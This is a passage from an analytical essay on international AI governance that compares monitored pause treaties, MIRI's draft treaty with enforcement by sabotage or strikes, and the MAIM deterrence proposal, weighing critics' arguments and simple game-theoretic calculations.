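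Gan then asks when cheating pays. In the main example, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the rival does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. It gets 0.6 if it waits while the other races. Without monitoring this is the prisoner's dilemma again. With monitoring, inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the rival has *w* months in which a discovery is still useful. The chance of discovery within that window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race, so a country does at least as well by complying when

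2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw),

which works out as m ≥ 0.383/w. If the window halves, the inspectors have to be twice as good.

Inspection with a higher discovery rate, *m*, costs more. Each country pays 27 × *m*, and cooperating is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence requires a window of at least 6.89 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less time than that. Better inspection could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

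| Cost of monitoring | Shortest window that works | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Main example | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Double | 13.79 months | It never starts |

Gan plans for a 36-month pause. In the low-cost case, cooperation lasts until too little of the pause remains for a secret program to catch up before the scheduled restart.

The inputs are illustrative, and the dates change a lot with them. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. If the rival needs two months to restart its program after a discovery, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, the date moves to month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so no agreement would be possible at the original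 cost of monitoring. Plan A's five-year pause is longer than anything in the table, but it begins at a higher level of ability, and these numbers don't show whether it would hold.

Some of Gan's assumptions make a pause look more fragile than it may be. Gan treats it as decisive when the follower passes the leader's frozen level, although in the same calibration the leader still wins the race to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model also assumes that the follower can use its whole program in secret. Under MIRI's draft, most chips would be under inspection, and a covert project would have only the hidden ones. But the model leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military and commercial secrets, which could matter a great deal to governments.

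The window shrinks because compute grows. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. By the same reasoning, a treaty that stopped the stock of chips from growing would stop the window from shrinking. MIRI's draft treaty instead tracks new chips and lets factories keep making them. MIRI concedes that dismantling the chips and the factories would leave much more time to stop a violator.

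Deterrence in this model is also weaker than it sounds. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of being discovered in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but at that rate a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The only penalty for being caught is that the other country resumes racing. Gan's example assumes that a race would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe. With the 80% risk that the underlying scenario implies, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume racing would not be believable until safety research had lowered that risk.

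## Whether a halt needs the threat of force, and whether MAIM supplies it

"Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," Hendrycks and colleagues write, and some states will then attempt an intelligence recursion. The history of arms control partly supports this. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite UN sanctions, so mild penalties don't hold every state. But the United States and Russia could have destroyed each other throughout their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and it still collapsed in 2019, when the United States accused Russia of cheating and withdrew. (Both cases appear in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues.) A general ability to do harm was not enough to preserve that treaty. A threat aimed at the violation itself might work better, and MAIM is supposed to provide one.

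### How MAIM is supposed to work

MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Suppose the United States begins an intelligence recursion. China learns of it through espionage and, fearing both an American success and an American loss of control, disables the project before it is finished. American leaders can foresee this and know that they cannot fully protect their data centers, so they never begin. The same reasoning applies if China is the one considering a project, and neither country has to sign an agreement.

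The possible responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities that threaten more than AI. Starting low gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder step is enough.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that states make this standoff safer by telling one another which projects they would attack and by building data centers far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to seek dominance. The two expect the standoff to hold for some years, until better verification makes a more stable arrangement possible. The standoff is meant to end in slow, multilaterally supervised recursion. The slow pace would presumably give people time to examine each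 generation of AI before it built the next.

David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher writing for himself, compared this plan in *Refining MAIM* (2025) with what deterrence normally requires. He lists seven conditions:

1. A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate clearly where it is.
4. They are credibly able to carry out their threat.
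5. They are credibly willing to.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the state would gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds problems under every heading, but considers the lack of a clear red line that rivals can monitor the main one.

### Red lines and inspections

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A company may legitimately use AI to write software autonomously, and the step from there to AI that designs a decisive weapon could be short. It is also hard to tell when the line has been crossed. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whether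 or not its developers wanted that. Developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words like "reasonable". If talking fails, a state can use a first, mild act of sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far.

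The comparison with the power grid is too favorable. An attacker knows whether it has blacked out a country, but a government may not know how much of the research at its own companies is done by AI, let alone at a rival's. Nor would any court decide what counts as a recursion, as courts do with "reasonable". It is hard to tell, for example, whether the "fully self-training" model that Zhipu wants to build would cross Hendrycks's line. Months of warning would help a rival only if it could tell when they had started.

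"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, which would show them more of what their rivals are doing. Abecassis thinks this is circular. A state threatens to attack if its rival crosses the line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed without the inspections that the threat was supposed to obtain. It could instead threaten things it can already see, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but states have reason to resist such blackmail, and Abecassis knows of no precedent for it.

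Hendrycks and Khoja don't directly answer the charge of circularity, but their essay suggests an answer. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. A state might learn enough by spying to make a believable first threat, and obtain inspections later. This probably resolves the circularity for as long as the spying works.

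Unfortunately, another part of the paper's plan would make spying harder. Security good enough to keep model weights from terrorists may also shut out foreign intelligence agencies. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, follows this through: anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want American AI companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the authors of "Superintelligence Strategy" acknowledge. (Hendrycks is the magazine's editor-in-chief.)

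### Whether sabotage would be enough

Abecassis expects that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. Both continued at a slower pace, and no form of attack ever halted development. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that a delay of a few months would achieve much, and expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI does more of the work and the error checking.

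Hendrycks and Khoja think present-day AI is more fragile than this. The leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. States could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project could protect itself against all these threats, but only by spending time and money it needs for the race.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND Corporation researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the prospect of losing a project would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses its program whether it halts or a rival destroys it, so it may as well take the chance of continuing.

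A short calculation shows how much more the threat needs to contain. Let V be the value that a state places on success, p the chance that sabotage stops it, and K everything else it suffers in that case, such as wasted money or a wider conflict. Trying is worth (1 − p)V − pK and holding back is worth 0, so the threat deters only when

K > V × (1 − p)/p.

If sabotage always works, any extra loss K is enough to deter the project. At p = 0.9, K has to exceed a ninth of V, and at p = 0.5 it has to exceed V itself. If V is permanent dominance over every rival, even a ninth of it is worth far more than some data centers. Abecassis also concludes that a threat merely to delay the project is too weak, so the deterring state would have to threaten things outside the project, which makes a war more likely. He grants that leaders are often risk-averse, and that a high chance of failure might deter them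 even if the gamble looked worthwhile on average.

The result depends on what leaders think they would win. If they accept the paper's view that a full-speed recursion would very likely end in a loss of control, V is small or negative, and they have little reason to proceed even without a threat. MAIM has to deter the leaders who expect to keep control, and those leaders also expect to gain the most by defying it.

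Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined rival would have to divert resources into protecting its project. Threats against the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, would push it toward safer ones. And a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe any state would press on despite the threats, however.

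This is a reasonable defense of a more modest claim, that rivals would slow a bid for dominance and make it more cautious. The paper said they would stop it. A slowdown is still worth something to people who want a pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count it in MAIM's favor that mutual deterrence slows both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. But they warn that AI-assisted surveillance and better defenses may make covert sabotage infeasible, leaving a missile strike as the only threat, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

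### Halts that rely on force

Abecassis wants much earlier red lines, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Rivals can see both long before anyone has a dangerous model, and a chip factory takes years to replace. Deterrence would then enforce a halt to all advanced AI development, not just its last stage, which would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja don't reject the idea, and they say that inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much AI to give up for a red line that everyone can see.

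Some pause advocates had accepted the need for force before "Superintelligence Strategy" appeared. Yudkowsky's 2023 op-ed in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for governments to shut down all large training runs, with no exceptions for militaries, and to keep lowering the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. It also called for them to track every AI chip sold and, if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This proposal is a moratorium backed by the threat of force, and the paragraph on voluntary moratoriums in "Superintelligence Strategy" does not address it.

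MIRI's draft treaty, which Abecassis co-wrote, sets out a procedure for the same idea. A member that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that fails, an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

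The draft also lets a member withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year the member must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it later works on superintelligence, it is as open to attack as any other state that does so. Scher and colleagues call this deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and say they spelled it out because clear incentives work better.

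| | Voluntary moratorium | Enforced halt (MIRI's draft) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | All development, or development past a dangerous capability | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Bids for dominance, above all a fast recursion |
| **Who checks** | Nobody with the power to inspect | An international technical body, plus the US and China separately | Each state's spies, perhaps inspectors later |
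| **What follows a violation** | Nothing agreed in advance | Usually sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes | Sabotage, with strikes if it fails |
| **How it ends** | When the participants decide | When safety research has a long record of success and other risks are under control | In a slow recursion under multilateral supervision |

The last two columns are more alike than the paper's rejection of a moratorium suggests, especially when the suspect is the United States or China. The Executive Council approves surprise inspections by consensus, so a suspect that sits on it could block one. However, the draft lets any member take Protective Actions on credible evidence, and the Council reviews them only afterward. In the worst case, one superpower decides for itself whether to attack the other's data centers, as it would under MAIM.

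The treaty would still make each power less likely to mistake a limited strike for the start of a war, because both would have agreed beforehand on where the line is, what an attacker may hit and when it has to stop. But the promise not to retaliate is part of the same treaty, and it would have to be kept by a state that had just broken that treaty. Anyone who distrusts treaties for the paper's reasons should expect the state to break that promise too.

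### Whether states would carry out the threat

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), by Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines MAIM as a prediction about what states will do and does not argue for a pause. It compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can see an attack coming, knows who launched it and expects a devastating reply. With AI, it may be unclear who attacked and whether the attack will work.

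Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong test, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation and a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That answers the point about attribution, but Wildeford and Delaney have a more serious objection, which is that a nuclear power can deter the sabotage. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that superintelligence would bring domination. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt, and that states will come to regard a bid for superintelligence as a grave provocation. Perhaps they will, but a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate against sabotage. Yudkowsky's airstrikes and MIRI's Protective Actions face the same difficulty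 whenever the target has nuclear weapons.

The precedents mostly involve weaker targets. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, when Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the effort to stop Iran's program as an example of what they have in mind. Mowshowitz points to North Korea, which correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons, and notes that states have rarely carried out preventive strikes, even when the strikes made strategic sense.

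"Superintelligence Strategy" says MAIM is already the default regime. A related TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, more cautiously predicts that it will become the default as nations wake up to the possibility. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, if the stakes were so obvious, nobody had yet gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage AI projects. Covert sabotage is hard to see from outside, so public silence would prove little about it. But a threat deters only if the other side hears it, and the United States and China did not specify in their announcements after their 2026 summits which AI projects would provoke an attack. Their new dialogue might be a place to do so.

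In his later essay, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these figures imply a 42% chance that China delays American AI in this way, but only about a 25% chance that it does so and the United States then backs down. These are one person's guesses, but they leave a substantial chance of an attack that doesn't lead to a settlement, which is the danger that worries MAIM's critics at RAND.

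Two of those critics have since proposed alternatives that rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to race or to attack. Such resilience addresses the fear of losing to another state, but it would probably do much less against a superintelligence that no state controlled, and that danger is the main reason MIRI wants a halt.
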